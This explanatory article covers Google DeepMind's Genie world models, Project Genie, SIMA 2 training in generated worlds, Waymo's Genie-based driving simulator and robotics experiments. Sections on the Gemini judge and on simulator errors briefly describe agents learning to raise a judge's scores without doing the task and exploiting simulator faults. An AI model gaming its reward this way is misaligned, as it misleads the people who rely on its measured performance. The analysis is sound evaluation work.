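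Genie 3 draws each frame from a range of plausible ones, so a puzzle may not work the same way for every player. Suppose a player has to find a key and open a door with it. In a conventional game, a rule connects the key to the door, so the designer can test the puzzle once and know that it will work for every player. In Genie 3, the door might open for one player, stay shut for another and turn into a bookcase for a third. If two people played together, both would also have to see the same door. Andrew Marok, an analyst at Raymond James quoted by Sherwood News, made a similar point, that finished games use predictable systems for reasons that are "structural, not cosmetic".

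Bromberg has an obvious interest in saying that the world still needs game engines, but his argument follows from how Genie works, so it would hold even with a sharper picture and hour-long sessions. The one-minute limit and 720p picture are weaker objections, because Google could fix both without changing the method.

Game developers asked by PocketGamer.biz's *Mobile Mavens* mostly saw Project Genie as useful at the start of a project. Stuart De Ville, who runs an independent studio, pointed out that developers throw away much of their early work, so producing it faster would save skilled artists time. Rebecca Liao, who heads the company Saga, objected that users can't export the worlds as code. A team could therefore use Project Genie to decide whether an underwater game was worth making, but would then have to build it from scratch. Oscar Clark of Fundamentally Games added that players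 need to learn their way around a place and return to it, which generative AI handles badly.

Wenfeng Yang, a games consultant turned investor, took the threat seriously and expected a real short-term effect on engine companies. Bromberg proposed using Unity's software to convert the video generated by world models into scenes with fixed rules. Unity was also preparing a tool to create complete casual games from written instructions. A small studio might find that tool more useful than Genie, because the games would run in a conventional engine.

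Alexandre Moufarek, the product lead for Project Genie, said at GDC that the technology was nowhere near the stage where someone could simply make a game with it, Carcasole reports. He said Google DeepMind was more interested in artificial general intelligence and in worlds for AI agents to explore. In May, heise online reported after interviewing Parker-Holder and Rivas that the team was thinking mainly of robotics and of simulating disasters.

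Games are still part of Google DeepMind's plans, though. In August, Moufarek and Bolton (2026) wrote in *From Atari to EVE Online* that the company was working with game developers on prototypes of new kinds of gameplay.

### Real places and more countries

On 19 May 2026, at its I/O developer conference, Google began opening Project Genie to adult AI Ultra subscribers worldwide. *Simulate real-world places with Project Genie and Street View* (Rivas, Herbert and Segaran, 2026) specifies the $200 plan. Sessions still lasted 60 seconds, at 720p and 24 frames per second, according to Engadget's *Project Genie adds Google Street View integration*.

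The same update let users start from a real place. They pick a location in the United States on a map, optionally choose a style, and describe a character. The system then bases the opening scene on pictures from Street View, Google's collection of street-level photographs. One example shows the Golden Gate Bridge under the sea, surrounded by schools of fish. Another shows the Fort Worth Stockyards in Texas in black and white, as they might have looked in the 1920s. Rivas told heise online that the idea came from users, who kept typing requests such as "show me my hometown".

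In August 2025, Google listed real places among the things Genie 3 could not reproduce accurately. Street View helps with the starting point, but the model generates the rest as it would in any other world. A user who starts outside a childhood home may recognise the front of the house, then turn the corner into a street that doesn't exist. This hardly matters to someone who wants to scuba dive around a bridge, but it makes such a world unsuitable for learning a route.

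### The November upgrades

*Genie 4 is now available* (Rivas and Kumar, 2026) announced a new version of Project Genie on 18 November. The new version added Genie 4, along with a community gallery and an agent that helps users create worlds, and kept Genie 3 with several improvements. Subscribers to AI Pro, a lower tier, could join a waiting list.

overfeed.news' *Google DeepMind releases Genie 4 world model to AI Ultra subscribers* (2026) reports that Genie 3 sessions now last up to three minutes and can start from a 360-degree panorama. If an ordinary picture covers 90 degrees, the model has to generate the other three quarters of the surroundings when the user turns round. A panorama supplies a view in every direction, although the model still has to generate what lies behind walls and trees.

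AlternativeTo's *Google opens Project Genie with Genie 4 for AI Ultra users* (2026) lists two more additions, world chaining and real-time events. Chaining appears to let users continue from one world into another. Real-time events let Genie 3's subscribers change a world by typing, a feature Google first demonstrated 15 months earlier. All video and audio from Project Genie also carries SynthID, Google's hidden watermark, so Google's software can identify a clip as AI-generated after someone posts it elsewhere.

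The longer sessions let the public test Genie 3's memory. Under the old limit, no user could look for something that had been out of view for more than a minute. Now a user can knock over a jar, walk away and come back nearly two minutes later to see whether it is still on its side.

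## Agents, cars and robots in Genie worlds

Google DeepMind's main reason for building Genie is to give AI agents somewhere to practise. Genie 1 didn't test this idea, since the agent in its CoinRun experiment learned from recordings of the real game and then played it. Google DeepMind has since put its SIMA agents into Genie 2 and Genie 3 worlds, and in one experiment an agent's scores rose after it practised there. Waymo, the self-driving taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, has adapted Genie 3 to test the software that drives its cars. Neither company has published a measurement showing that time in a Genie world improved a machine's performance outside Genie worlds.

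### The loop between agent and world

An agent uses Genie much as a person does. Suppose its instruction is to open the red door of a cabin:

1. Genie generates a frame that shows the cabin.
2. The agent receives the frame and the instruction, and chooses an action, such as pressing W to walk forward.
3. Genie receives the key press and generates the next frame, in which the cabin is slightly larger.
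4. The exchange repeats until the agent stops or the time runs out.

Only the agent receives the instruction. It draws each action from a distribution

π(action *n* | frames 1 to *n* − 1, goal),

while Genie predicts each frame from the earlier frames and the actions, without the goal. Parker-Holder and Fruchter write that Genie 3, like any other environment, "is not aware of the agent's goal". If Genie received the instruction too, it could draw an open door whatever keys the agent pressed, and the test would reveal nothing about the agent.

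Engineers call this arrangement closed-loop simulation. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), a paper on a comparable model for driving, defines it as simulation in which the driving software's actions directly influence what its sensors receive next. A recording can't respond to those actions. If the software brakes a second earlier than the original driver did, the recording still shows the view from further up the road.

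Unlike a conventional game, Genie provides no record of what has happened. The program behind CoinRun registers when the character touches the coin, but Genie 2 and Genie 3 produce only pictures, so a person or another model has to look at them and decide whether the agent succeeded.

### From two doors to longer tasks

SIMA stands for Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agent. According to *SIMA 2* (2025), Google DeepMind's announcement of the agent's successor, the first version learned more than 600 skills in commercial video games, such as climbing a ladder or opening a map. It worked from the screen image and used a virtual keyboard and mouse, without access to the game's inner workings. Genie 2 takes keyboard and mouse input and returns images, so the two systems are easy to connect.

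For the first test, Imagen 3 generated an image of an adventurer on a forest path between two cabins, one with a red door and the other with a blue door. Parker-Holder and colleagues told SIMA to open the blue door in one run and the red door in another, and published a clip of each. A world model that always moved the character to the left-hand cabin would pass only one of these tests. Both runs started from the same image, so the change in instructions could affect the outcome only through SIMA's key presses.

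In another scene, a knight stood in a stone chamber with three archways, and the researchers told SIMA to go up the stairs, to the plants or to the middle door. To find the plants, the agent had to recognise glowing vegetation through an arch. The researchers also used SIMA to test Genie 2 by telling the agent to turn around or go behind a house and checking whether the surroundings stayed consistent.

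The clips show that the loop can work, but not how often it does. The results also depend on both models, so if the character had walked into a tree, the cause might have been a bad decision by SIMA or a key press that Genie 2 failed to follow. Parker-Holder and colleagues wrote that both the agent and the generated environments still had substantial room for improvement.

With Genie 3, Google DeepMind gave a newer version of SIMA several goals in each world. Parker-Holder and Fruchter argue that the model's better consistency allows longer sequences of actions and therefore more complex goals. For example, an agent that sees a target and then spends 30 seconds walking around an obstacle needs the target to still be there when it reaches the other side. Genie 3's memory of up to a minute should make that possible in theory.

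SIMA could send only navigation actions, so its goals in Genie 3 were all to reach something. Parker-Holder and Fruchter presented this as a check that Genie 3 worlds were compatible with future agent training. They published clips of the agent pursuing its goals but no success rates. Nobody had yet reported training an agent in a Genie world.

### How SIMA 2 practised in generated cities

That changed in November 2025 with SIMA 2. The technical report *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes an agent built on Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast version of Google's language model. The agent receives video frames at 720p, the same resolution Genie 3 produces. It writes its decisions as structured text, which a program converts into mouse clicks, mouse movements and presses of 96 possible keys.

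Gemini needed a lot of training to act in this way. Without it, Flash-Lite completed 3.2 per cent of the automatically scored tasks in the SIMA Team's ten training environments, and the larger Gemini Pro completed 7.0 per cent. The team trained Flash-Lite on recordings of people playing games, with their key presses and written descriptions of their actions. The team then used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. The trained agent, SIMA 2, succeeded about twice as often as the first SIMA.

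The team tested whether the agent could cope with unfamiliar places by trying it in two games it had never trained on. Of 50 kinds of Minecraft task, SIMA 2 completed 26 and the first SIMA completed two. In NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, Julian Togelius, a games researcher at the university, called SIMA 2 an interesting result because earlier attempts to train one system on many games had not succeeded.

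Genie 3's photorealistic worlds were even less like SIMA 2's training data, which came only from games and research environments. The SIMA Team generated a range of city and natural scenes and reports that the agent could find its way to particular points of interest in them. For this part of the evaluation, the team describes and illustrates what the agent did but doesn't give a success rate.

The self-improvement experiment came next, and it is the only published case of an agent learning inside Genie. The team used city scenes for training and kept natural scenes for testing. Most of the tasks involved navigation. The training worked as follows:

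1. SIMA 2 attempted a task in a city scene, such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop.
2. A separate Gemini model watched the video of the attempt and gave it a score from 0 to 100. Its instructions covered whether the agent had completed the task and whether it had avoided unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counted as success.
3. The attempt and its score joined a collection of the agent's own experience.
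4. The team trained the agent on this collection.

After training, SIMA 2 scored higher than the original agent on nearly all of the city tasks, often by 25 points or more. It also did better on most of the tasks in natural scenes, such as reaching a red mushroom.

The 25 points are on Gemini's 100-point scale, so they don't mean the agent succeeded 25 per cent more often. A rise from 30 to 55 turns a failure into a success, while a rise from 60 to 85 might only mean the agent took a more direct route.

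The result in natural scenes is more informative because it rules out the possibility that SIMA 2 had only memorised the city streets. But Genie 3 generated both the cities and the forests. If Genie 3 lets characters slide past obstacles that would stop them in reality, an agent that learned to push through obstacles in the city would also do better in the forest. To rule this out, the SIMA Team would have had to test the agent in an environment that Genie had not made, such as a conventional game with similar navigation tasks. The technical report includes no such test for the agent trained in Genie 3.

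### Gemini as the judge

In its other environments, the SIMA Team had three ways to measure success. In research environments, a program could use the internal state to check whether a cube had left the ground, for example. In commercial games, a program could read messages on the screen, such as a notice that the player had collected wood. For everything else, five people watched each video and rated it independently.

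The first method is impossible in Genie 3 because it stores no objects whose positions a program could check. The second rarely applies because Genie worlds don't normally display a message when the player finds, for example, a lollipop. The third would have worked, but the report includes no human ratings for the Genie experiment. The team had adjusted the Gemini judge's instructions until its scores agreed with human preferences on a small set of videos.

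One Gemini model acted and another scored its actions. If both mistake a red ball for a red mushroom, the agent receives a high score for walking to the ball, and training strengthens the mistake. An agent trained on a judge's scores can also learn behavior that merely raises those scores, such as stopping in front of the target at an angle that looks convincing on video.

An experiment with ASKA, a Viking survival game that SIMA 2 had not seen, suggests that the judge is still useful. At first, the agent scored above 50 on fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After several rounds of practice, it passed all of them, and its average exceeded that of people with hours of experience in the game. These scores also came from Gemini. In a separate run, Gemini set the tasks as well, and the researchers then gave the resulting agent instructions themselves as it played. It built a shelter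 within an hour, getting much further than the original SIMA 2 had. The game requires the player to gather the right materials and build the shelter, so the agent couldn't have done this just by looking successful on video.

No comparable check exists for the Genie experiment. Google DeepMind's announcement calls self-improvement in Genie worlds "a major milestone", while the technical report describes it as the "first preliminary working example" of an agent learning in a universal world model. The result is fairly described as preliminary, but "universal" is generous for a model that offers a small set of actions. The phrase goes back to Jeff Clune, a member of the SIMA 2 team, who suggested in 2019 that agents could learn endlessly inside a neural network that could simulate any kind of environment.

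Short sessions are a practical obstacle to that plan. The ASKA shelter took up to an hour, but Genie 3 supports a few minutes of continuous interaction and, according to Google DeepMind, Genie 4 supports about a minute. SIMA 2 also has a short memory, which keeps its responses fast, and it still has trouble with tasks that need many steps. For now, generated worlds can offer an agent great variety in short tasks, such as finding a mushroom, but conventional games are better for practising longer ones, such as building a house. The Genie 4 page lists teaching SIMA new skills in generated worlds as a future application.

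### A driving simulator made from Genie 3

Waymo has more urgent uses for a simulator than SIMA's developers do, because its software already drives passengers. Waymo (2026) announced the Waymo World Model in February. By then its software, the Waymo Driver, had covered nearly 200 million miles on roads without a human driver and billions more in simulation. But even 200 million miles on roads contain few examples of the strangest situations, and some of these, such as meeting a tornado, can't be staged.

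According to Waymo, most companies train their driving simulators from scratch on recordings from their own cars. These simulators have trouble with anything the cars never encountered. Genie 3 had already learned from a very large and varied collection of videos, presumably including things a company's cars may never encounter, such as elephants. Waymo therefore started from Genie 3 and trained it further for driving, which is called post-training.

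This training had to add a second kind of output. Waymo's cars carry cameras and lidar, a sensor that sends out laser pulses and times their reflections. The distance to an object is

distance = speed of light × return time ÷ 2,

so a pulse that hits an elephant 30 metres away comes back after about 200 nanoseconds. Many such measurements form a point cloud, a three-dimensional outline of the surroundings. Genie 3 generates only flat video, and the Waymo World Model generates camera images and matching lidar data for Waymo's particular sensors.

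Waymo hasn't explained the training in detail, but the model plausibly learned from the company's recordings how shapes in a camera image correspond to distances in a point cloud, then applied this to animals that no Waymo car had scanned. The generated image and point cloud must agree. If the image shows an elephant at 30 metres but the point cloud puts it at 35, the Driver has to resolve a conflict that might never occur on a road, and engineers learn little from its reaction.

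Engineers can control a simulation in three ways:

| Control | What the engineer supplies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Driving actions | The movements of Waymo's own car | The car proceeds where it originally gave way |
| Scene layout | Roads, traffic lights and other road users | Another vehicle in a chosen position |
| Language | A written description | Snow in a tropical city |

Engineers can use driving actions to simulate what would have happened if the car had behaved differently. For example, Waymo suggests testing whether the Waymo Driver could safely have driven more confidently instead of yielding. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* and Waymo both argue that simulators that reconstruct a recorded scene are badly suited to this. Gaussian splatting, for instance, can show the street only from places near the original route, because the cameras never recorded the rest. The Waymo World Model generates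 plausible scenery for the missing parts.

Some questions, though, may depend on what the recording missed. Suppose the Driver waited behind a parked van, and an engineer wants to know whether it could have pulled out. That depends on whether a cyclist was coming along the hidden side of the van. The recording doesn't show one, so the model has to generate the hidden side with or without one. Engineers can use the scene layout to try the manoeuvre both ways, which is a good test of the Driver's caution but can't establish what would have happened that day.

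Language prompts give the most freedom, and Waymo used them for its strangest scenes. In these, the Waymo Driver encounters a tornado, an elephant, a lion, a pedestrian dressed as a *Tyrannosaurus rex* or a tumbleweed the size of a car. In other scenes it drives away from a fire or through a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. More ordinary dangers include a lorry facing the wrong way and blocking the road, and a vehicle with furniture balanced on its roof.

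The model can also convert footage from an ordinary camera, such as a dashcam, into what Waymo's sensors would have recorded. Waymo calls this its most realistic and factual form of simulation, since the scene is real. The lidar data is still an estimate, because a dashcam doesn't measure distances with a laser.

Long scenes are a problem for the Waymo World Model, as they are for Genie. Waymo says they take more computation and make it harder to keep the quality stable, so it has built a more efficient variant that simulates longer scenes with what it calls a "dramatic reduction in compute". It gives no figures for the saving and doesn't say whether the variant is distilled from the full model. In the published examples, the Driver passes a stationary vehicle on a motorway and climbs a steep street among motorcyclists.

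A model that needs less computing power matters because testing requires many repetitions. Ten thousand one-minute drives would take almost seven days on hardware that runs a single simulation in real time. An engineer who wants to test every change to the Driver on that many scenes would need many sets of that hardware or a model that uses much less of it.

### No published safety gain

Waymo argues that rehearsing rare events prepares the Driver for them and creates a more rigorous safety benchmark. That is plausible, but Waymo's announcement contained no benchmark results or independent evaluations, as The Decoder noted in *Waymo taps Google DeepMind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*. Waymo doesn't appear to have published evidence since then that the World Model has made its cars safer.

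Such evidence would be hard to collect from the road. If a dangerous event happened once every 10 million miles, the Driver would meet it 20 times in 200 million miles. If it handled the event badly 10 per cent of the time, it would fail twice. If simulation then halved the failure rate, the company would see one failure in the next 200 million miles instead of two, a difference that chance could easily produce. Encounters with tornadoes are too rare to ever provide even this much data.

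Common situations would be easier to measure, and Waymo has had trouble with some of them. Transport Topics reported that two US safety agencies were investigating several incidents in Austin in which Waymo cars failed to stop for parked school buses. Waymo had also filed a voluntary software recall over these violations. A simulator with adjustable layouts could generate thousands of variations of a scene with a parked school bus, and the company could compare the number of violations before and after using them. The examples in Waymo's announcement do not include school buses.

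Waymo publishes safety research that uses simulation. In *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, Kusano and colleagues (2026) tested the version of the Driver that operated in San Francisco and Phoenix in a set of collision scenarios. They used a virtual test platform that Waymo had calibrated with data from years of development. Calibration means adjusting a simulator until it matches measurements. Waymo has many measurements of cars cutting in front of its vehicles but presumably none of encounters with elephants, so the World Model is hardest to check in the scenes for which Waymo most needs it.

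Scoring may be less of a problem for Waymo than for the SIMA Team. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system that keeps explicit descriptions of objects and roads alongside the numbers its networks learn. These descriptions give verifiable feedback to the Critic, the part that evaluates driving. For example, a program that has the positions of two cars can calculate whether they collided, without anyone judging from a video. Waymo hasn't explained how it scores drives in the Genie-based model.

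### Robot plans written as captions

In Google DeepMind's robotics experiment with Genie 4, Gemini 4 Argon, a model from Google's newest Gemini generation, writes a detailed plan for a task. Genie 4 receives the steps of the plan as text captions while it generates the scene, and shows a robot carrying them out. Google DeepMind calls the result "an infinite playground for robotics simulations" but reports no success rate and no trial with a real robot.

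A real robot arm needs a target position for each joint, many times a second, and has to grip an object hard enough to hold it without crushing it. A caption such as "the gripper lifts the mug" doesn't specify the joint positions or the grip force, so Genie 4 has to generate the movement itself, and it will tend to generate one that fits the caption. The simulation might help a developer notice that a plan puts the spoon in the drawer before opening the drawer, but it can't show whether a robot could pick up the spoon.

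The captions also give the world model information about the agent's goal. Genie 2 never received SIMA's instruction, so the agent had to open the door with its own key presses. In the robotics experiment, the world model is given a description of what is supposed to happen, so a generated scene that shows the task succeeding is mostly evidence that Genie 4 follows text well.

Another robot prompt on the Genie 4 page describes an industrial arm that dispenses liquid from a pipette into a laboratory plate, "triggering tiny electric sparks". A film-maker would want the sparks because they are in the prompt, but a laboratory testing a robot would want them only if the liquid and the plate would really produce them.

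Google has tried a similar method with Gemini Omni, a video model that contributes to Genie 4. *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) describes how Argon directed a pair of simulated robot hands to arrange five Scrabble tiles into the word "ARGON". Over 33 steps, Argon wrote actions with exact times, looked at frames from the resulting video and revised its next instructions, so it could respond to a misplaced tile. But the prompt also told Argon to state which areas of the table become empty after an object moves, which suggests that Omni did not reliably keep track of this by itself.

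The same article describes a case in which practice in simulation did carry over to a real robot, though it used neither Genie nor Omni. Argon controlled Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, which had to throw drink cans into a pedal bin. Argon first built a model of the bin in MuJoCo, a conventional physics simulator, and practised balancing on three legs there. The real robot then stepped on the pedal and dropped a can into the open bin. MuJoCo calculates forces and contacts from equations that people wrote, so an engineer can look up the simulated pedal's stiffness and correct it, which isn't possible in Genie.

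heise online reports that robotics teams are still working on what it calls the control problem, whether a robot can reliably grasp any object and walk on any surface. The next problem is understanding human behaviour in unpredictable situations, where Parker-Holder sees the greatest potential for world models. That makes sense, because videos contain many examples of behaviour that no one can write an equation for, such as a toddler running across a kitchen. But Google DeepMind still lists complex interactions between several independent agents among Genie 4's weaknesses.

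### Learning the simulator's mistakes

The main objection to training machines in generated worlds is that the machines may learn the worlds' errors along with the task. In an early example, Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom controller learned to stop the simulated monsters from firing.

Training makes this likely even if nobody intends it. A learning agent tries many strategies and keeps those that score best. Each score in the simulator is the strategy's true value plus an error:

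simulated score = real score + error.

Suppose ten strategies would all score 50 in reality, and the simulator's errors in scoring them follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best of the ten will appear to score about 65 on average, and the best of a thousand about 82. The winner would still score 50 in reality, because the agent has selected the strategy that the simulator overrates most. More training in the same simulator makes the apparent improvement larger.

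Genie's errors are less random than those in this example, and some could be dangerous. When Google DeepMind demonstrated typed events by adding a herd of deer to a ski slope, Engadget noted that the deer didn't move very realistically. A car trained to avoid such deer might learn to predict that real deer will drift in a straight line. It would then be worse prepared for them than a car that had no training on deer and slowed down for anything unfamiliar.

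Training an agent in varied worlds partly protects against it learning to exploit a simulator's faults. An agent that practises in ten thousand different worlds can't gain much from a fault in one of them, and Genie produces variety more easily than any conventional simulator. Ha and Schmidhuber got better results in the real game after they made their simulated one less predictable. But variety doesn't help with a fault that all the worlds share. If the network that generates the worlds makes floors slightly too slippery, the agent will encounter the same fault in every world.

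Agents can learn skills in a learned simulator that carry over to the original game, as Ha and Schmidhuber's best controller and the Atari agents trained inside DIAMOND did. In both cases, the researchers had trained the simulator on that game, so they could test the agent in the original and measure its score. They couldn't do the same for the sweet shop where SIMA 2 looked for a lollipop, because it has no original. Togelius adds that reality is "both harder and easier than video games", so skill in a game may not predict skill in a real kitchen.

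Evaluation is less exposed to this problem than training, because the software under test isn't learning to exploit the simulator's errors. Failures that never show up in the simulator are more worrying. If generated pedestrians always step back onto the kerb in time, driving software that fails to brake for them will still pass.

Waabi, which develops self-driving lorries and sells its own approach to simulation, argues that the most direct way to measure realism is to compare how a vehicle drives in a simulated scenario and in an identical real one. Many researchers instead compare overall statistics, such as the range of speeds or the number of times the vehicle brakes hard, which can hide large errors. For example, a real lorry might stop 2 metres from an obstacle in one scenario and 6 metres from it in another, while the simulated lorry stops at 6 metres in the first and 2 metres in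 the second. The statistics would match exactly, although the simulator was wrong by 4 metres both times.

Waymo is well placed to run this paired test on its Genie-based model because it has recordings of real drives, and its announcement shows the World Model simulating past drives along their original routes. The company could run the Driver in each simulated version and measure how far its braking and steering differ from what the same software did on the road. For the tornado, it could test only parts of the scene, such as whether generated lidar data in heavy rain matches recordings from real storms.

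## Genie 4: photorealistic worlds with sound

Google DeepMind announced Genie 4 on 27 October 2026, nearly 15 months after Genie 3. Its worlds have sound and can look like filmed footage, and users can change them by typing while they explore. One prompt on Google's page for the model asks for a crowded rural railway station in 1980s Japan, with a long red train on the nearest track and an inspector in a navy uniform. Genie 3 would have generated the station without sound, but in Genie 4 the user should hear the crowd, and the inspector can talk.

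Earlier in 2026, Parker-Holder named moving people, ambient sound and 4K resolution as gaps between Genie and the real world. Genie 4 addresses the first two. Its resolution is still 720p, according to Google's *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API* (2026), and Kárník's *To musíte vyzkoušet* (2026) gives the frame rate as 24 per second, also unchanged from Genie 3. A 4K frame has nine times as many pixels as a 720p frame, and the model would have to generate all of them in the same 42 milliseconds.

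### Realistic people, cloth and water

Google could make Genie more realistic without adding pixels, because realism also depends on how closely light, skin and movement resemble those in real footage. A 720p video from an old phone often looks more real than a 4K video game. Google DeepMind writes that in Genie 4 objects collide, water flows, trees sway in the wind and characters "move – and behave – naturally".

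People are hard to simulate convincingly because almost anyone notices when a walk looks wrong, whereas few viewers could say how a particular wave should break. TechTalks found people in Genie 3 worlds who appeared to walk backwards. One Genie 4 example follows an extravagantly dressed man through the narrow backstage corridors of a theatre while performers rehearse, put on make-up and hurry to the stage. Another tests cloth, with a stream of pink satin that winds through a meadow and billows in the wind.

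Many of the prompts describe the surroundings and the character separately, as in Project Genie. The character can be an object, such as a watermelon on a stone plinth in one example and an empty rowing boat in another.

Google says that all the recordings on the page come from real-time sessions, like those of Genie 3, and that it shortened them. A cut can remove the moment when a face changes, so the recordings show how good a Genie 4 world can look but not how long it stays that way.

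The prompts are only weak evidence of faults in Genie 4, because people who write prompts often add prohibitions out of habit. One prompt for an underwater scene specifies exactly two axolotls, repeats the number further down and ends with "Do not mix animal species or add legs!" Somebody may well have added that line after seeing an axolotl with too many legs. Several other prompts rule out any look of a video game or computer graphics. One for an illustrated city excludes all readable text, from shop signs to posters, which Genie 4 renders badly.

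### Sound that follows the user

*Native audio* is sound that the model generates together with the picture. Genie 4 is Google's first real-time world model with native audio, according to Gangwar (2026) in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*. A film studio can add footsteps to finished footage, but in a playable world their timing depends on when the user presses a key, so the model has to generate the sound during play.

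The sound also has to match what the user does. Leaves should crunch at the moment a boot lands on them. A river straight ahead should grow louder as the user approaches, then move towards the left ear when the user turns right. If the sound has 48,000 samples per second, a common rate for video, the model has to generate 2,000 samples per stereo channel for every frame. Google has not said whether a single network produces both the picture and the sound.

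Speech is harder to generate than footsteps because it lasts longer and the words have to make sense. A footstep is over within a few frames, but a three-second sentence lasts for 72, and the model has to keep the voice, words and lips in sync throughout, even if the user walks behind the speaker. らぼまる's *Genie 4、Google AI Ultra対象ユーザーに提供開始* (2026) quotes Google's description of audio that ranges "from ambient soundscapes to character dialogue", and the Genie 4 page says that characters "can speak directly with you".

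Developers can't yet use live audio or video input with Genie 4, according to the Chinese news site ifeng, which summarised Google DeepMind's developer documentation on 20 November. A user can type a question to the station inspector and hear a spoken reply, but can't ask it through a microphone.

In one example, a man plays a brass saxophone on a platform floating in a lake. The prompt asks for realistic saxophone sound and no background music. This is a demanding test because a saxophonist could check whether the man's fingers match the notes. Google DeepMind lists the accuracy of real-time audio among the model's limitations, but it doesn't specify whether the usual problem is timing, speech or the wrong sound.

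### What Gemini contributes

Going by Google's descriptions, earlier Genie models each generated worlds with a single dynamics model. Genie 4 also uses models from the Gemini family. Google DeepMind writes that Gemini Omni, its video model, "anchors simulations in real-world appearance and behavior". Other Gemini models interpret the user's prompts, plan events and help keep the world coherent.

"Anchors" could mean several things. Google might have started from Omni's trained network and trained it further to respond to key presses, much as Waymo started from Genie 3 and trained it to produce lidar data. It might have used Omni's videos as training material, or made Genie 4 a distilled version of Omni. Omni could also supply pictures during a session for Genie 4 to follow. But Genie 4 has only about 42 milliseconds per frame, which leaves little time to run a second large video model during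 play, so Google probably used Omni mostly before the session began. On its page, Google doesn't specify which of these it means, and it omits Genie 4's size, its training data and whether it uses diffusion.

gen-ai.news' *Google’s next Genie AI model generates more realistic experiences* (2026) names Gemini 3.8 Flash as the engine underneath Genie 4. That is more likely to be the model that interprets prompts and plans events than the one that draws the frames, since Google credits realistic appearance to Omni.

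A planner is useful because many instructions describe more than one event. If the user types that a thief steals the inspector's hat, the thief has to approach, grab the hat and run, and the inspector has to notice. A model that predicts only the next frame has no obvious place to store the later steps while it generates the first, but a language model can list all the steps and pass them on in order.

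Google says the result is "plausible cause-and-effect sequences". "Plausible" is accurate, because a language model predicts what usually happens after a theft but doesn't calculate whether this thief could outrun this inspector. That is enough for a film scene, but in an engineering simulation someone would still have to check that the effects would follow from the causes.

### From a typed sentence to rain

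Suppose a user is walking along the station platform and types, "It starts to rain, and the inspector tells me the train is late." Google has disclosed some of what happens next:

1. The sentence travels to a Google data centre. The world is still running, so Genie 4 presumably keeps generating a dry platform in the meantime.
2. A Gemini model interprets the sentence and makes a plan. It might have the sky darken first, then have passengers open umbrellas, and then send the inspector over to speak. Google confirms that Gemini interprets prompts and plans, but it has not published an example of a plan for an ordinary session.
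3. The plan reaches Genie 4 in some form. In Google's robotics experiment, Gemini's steps arrived as text captions while the scene was running, and ordinary instructions may take the same route. Google charges developers for text output as well as video, which would suit a system that writes out its plans, although the text could equally be something else.
4. Genie 4 generates new frames and sounds that fit both the plan and the recent past.
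5. The first drops appear about one to two seconds after the user sends the sentence, according to the technology site Unite.AI, whose account of Google's implementation guide ifeng repeats. At 24 frames per second, that is 24 to 48 frames.

The fourth step amounts to drawing from a distribution of roughly this form:

P(frame *n*, sound *n* | earlier frames and sounds, actions 1 to *n*, plan).

Adding the rain is difficult because every earlier frame shows a dry platform. The model has to follow the plan rather than those frames for the rain, but keep the train, the hills and the inspector's face unchanged. Google has not explained how it trained the model to do this.

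The rain also has to continue after the frames that show it have left the model's memory, like the deer in Genie 3. If the user shelters in a windowless waiting room until the wet platform is no longer in memory, a Gemini model could keep a written record of the rain and pass it to Genie 4 when the user comes out. Google writes that Gemini's reasoning helps to maintain "coherence and continuity", which may refer to something like this, but it doesn't specify what information the Gemini models retain.

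If Gemini does keep such notes, they give Genie 4 a small part of what a game engine has, a record of the world that doesn't depend on recent pictures. Notes would help more with events than with appearances. A note can easily record that it is raining, but no practical description would let the model redraw the same cracks in the same wall.

Key presses take less time than typed instructions because they need no interpretation. On a fast connection, the picture responds after about 0.2 to 0.5 seconds, according to Unite.AI. One of Google's prompts describes a dragon race at 140 kilometres per hour, a speed at which a dragon would travel 8 to 19 metres before reacting to its rider. The delay would matter in a race, but much less on a walk through the station.

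Distance from the data centre adds to the delay. Google DeepMind runs Genie 4 for developers only in the United States, and control becomes noticeably jerky when a signal's round trip takes more than 150 milliseconds. Peters had found Genie 3 nearly unplayable because of its delays. The published range for Genie 4 gives users a better idea of what to expect, but half a second is a long delay when turning a character.

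### One minute or two?

After Google announced Genie 4, reports said its worlds last twice as long as Genie 3's. According to gen-ai.news, the maximum rose from one minute to roughly two. However, Google DeepMind's page for the model lists support for "around a minute of continuous interaction" as a limitation. A cut-off and a recommendation in the developer documentation together explain the difference.

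| Figure | Published in | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly two minutes | gen-ai.news, October | The longest session |
| 120 seconds | Developer documentation, November | The session limit |
| Around a minute | Genie 4 page | How long the model supports continuous interaction |
| First 45 to 90 seconds | Developer documentation, November | When pictures and objects are most consistent |

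A developer can keep a world open for two minutes, the product's session limit, but the model works well for about one minute. The last 30 to 75 seconds of a full session fall outside the period of best quality.

The doubling is relative to Project Genie's original one-minute session limit, not to how long Genie 3 could sustain a world. Google DeepMind's older product page lists "a few minutes of continuous interaction" as a limitation of Genie 3. By Google's figures, then, the session limit doubled, but the time the model could sustain a world became shorter.

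Google has not explained the decline, but realism probably contributes to it, because viewers tolerate slight changes of shape in a cartoon tree but not in a realistic face. The model also has to generate sound and follow plans in the same time per frame. Some of the difference may come from stricter judgement, since TechSpot, reporting on Google's talk in March, already gave a figure of only about a minute for Genie 3.

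Users of Genie 4 are more likely to see a world become inconsistent, because a session can continue well past the minute that the model supports. For example, the inspector's face may change by the second minute.

None of these figures measures memory. The developer documentation describes a rolling window of past frames and no lasting 3D objects, and the Genie 4 page doesn't give the window's length.

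### From trusted testers to subscribers

In October, only testers chosen by Google could use Genie 4. Rivas and Kumar opened it to eligible AI Ultra subscribers on 18 November, 22 days after the announcement, and let subscribers to the cheaper AI Pro plan join a waiting list. Genie 3 had taken almost six months to reach subscribers. Jörg Schock of the German site SmartHome Kompass pointed out that Google DeepMind's announcement didn't include prices or countries.

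Project Genie's new agent lets people build a custom world through ordinary conversation, overfeed.news reports. Google hasn't described in detail how the agent works, but a subscriber could presumably describe a scene briefly and leave the agent to fill in details that might otherwise need a long prompt. Google's own prompt for a room full of porcelain animals runs to hundreds of words and covers the varnish on a magic wand, the dust in the glaze and the distortion of the camera lens.

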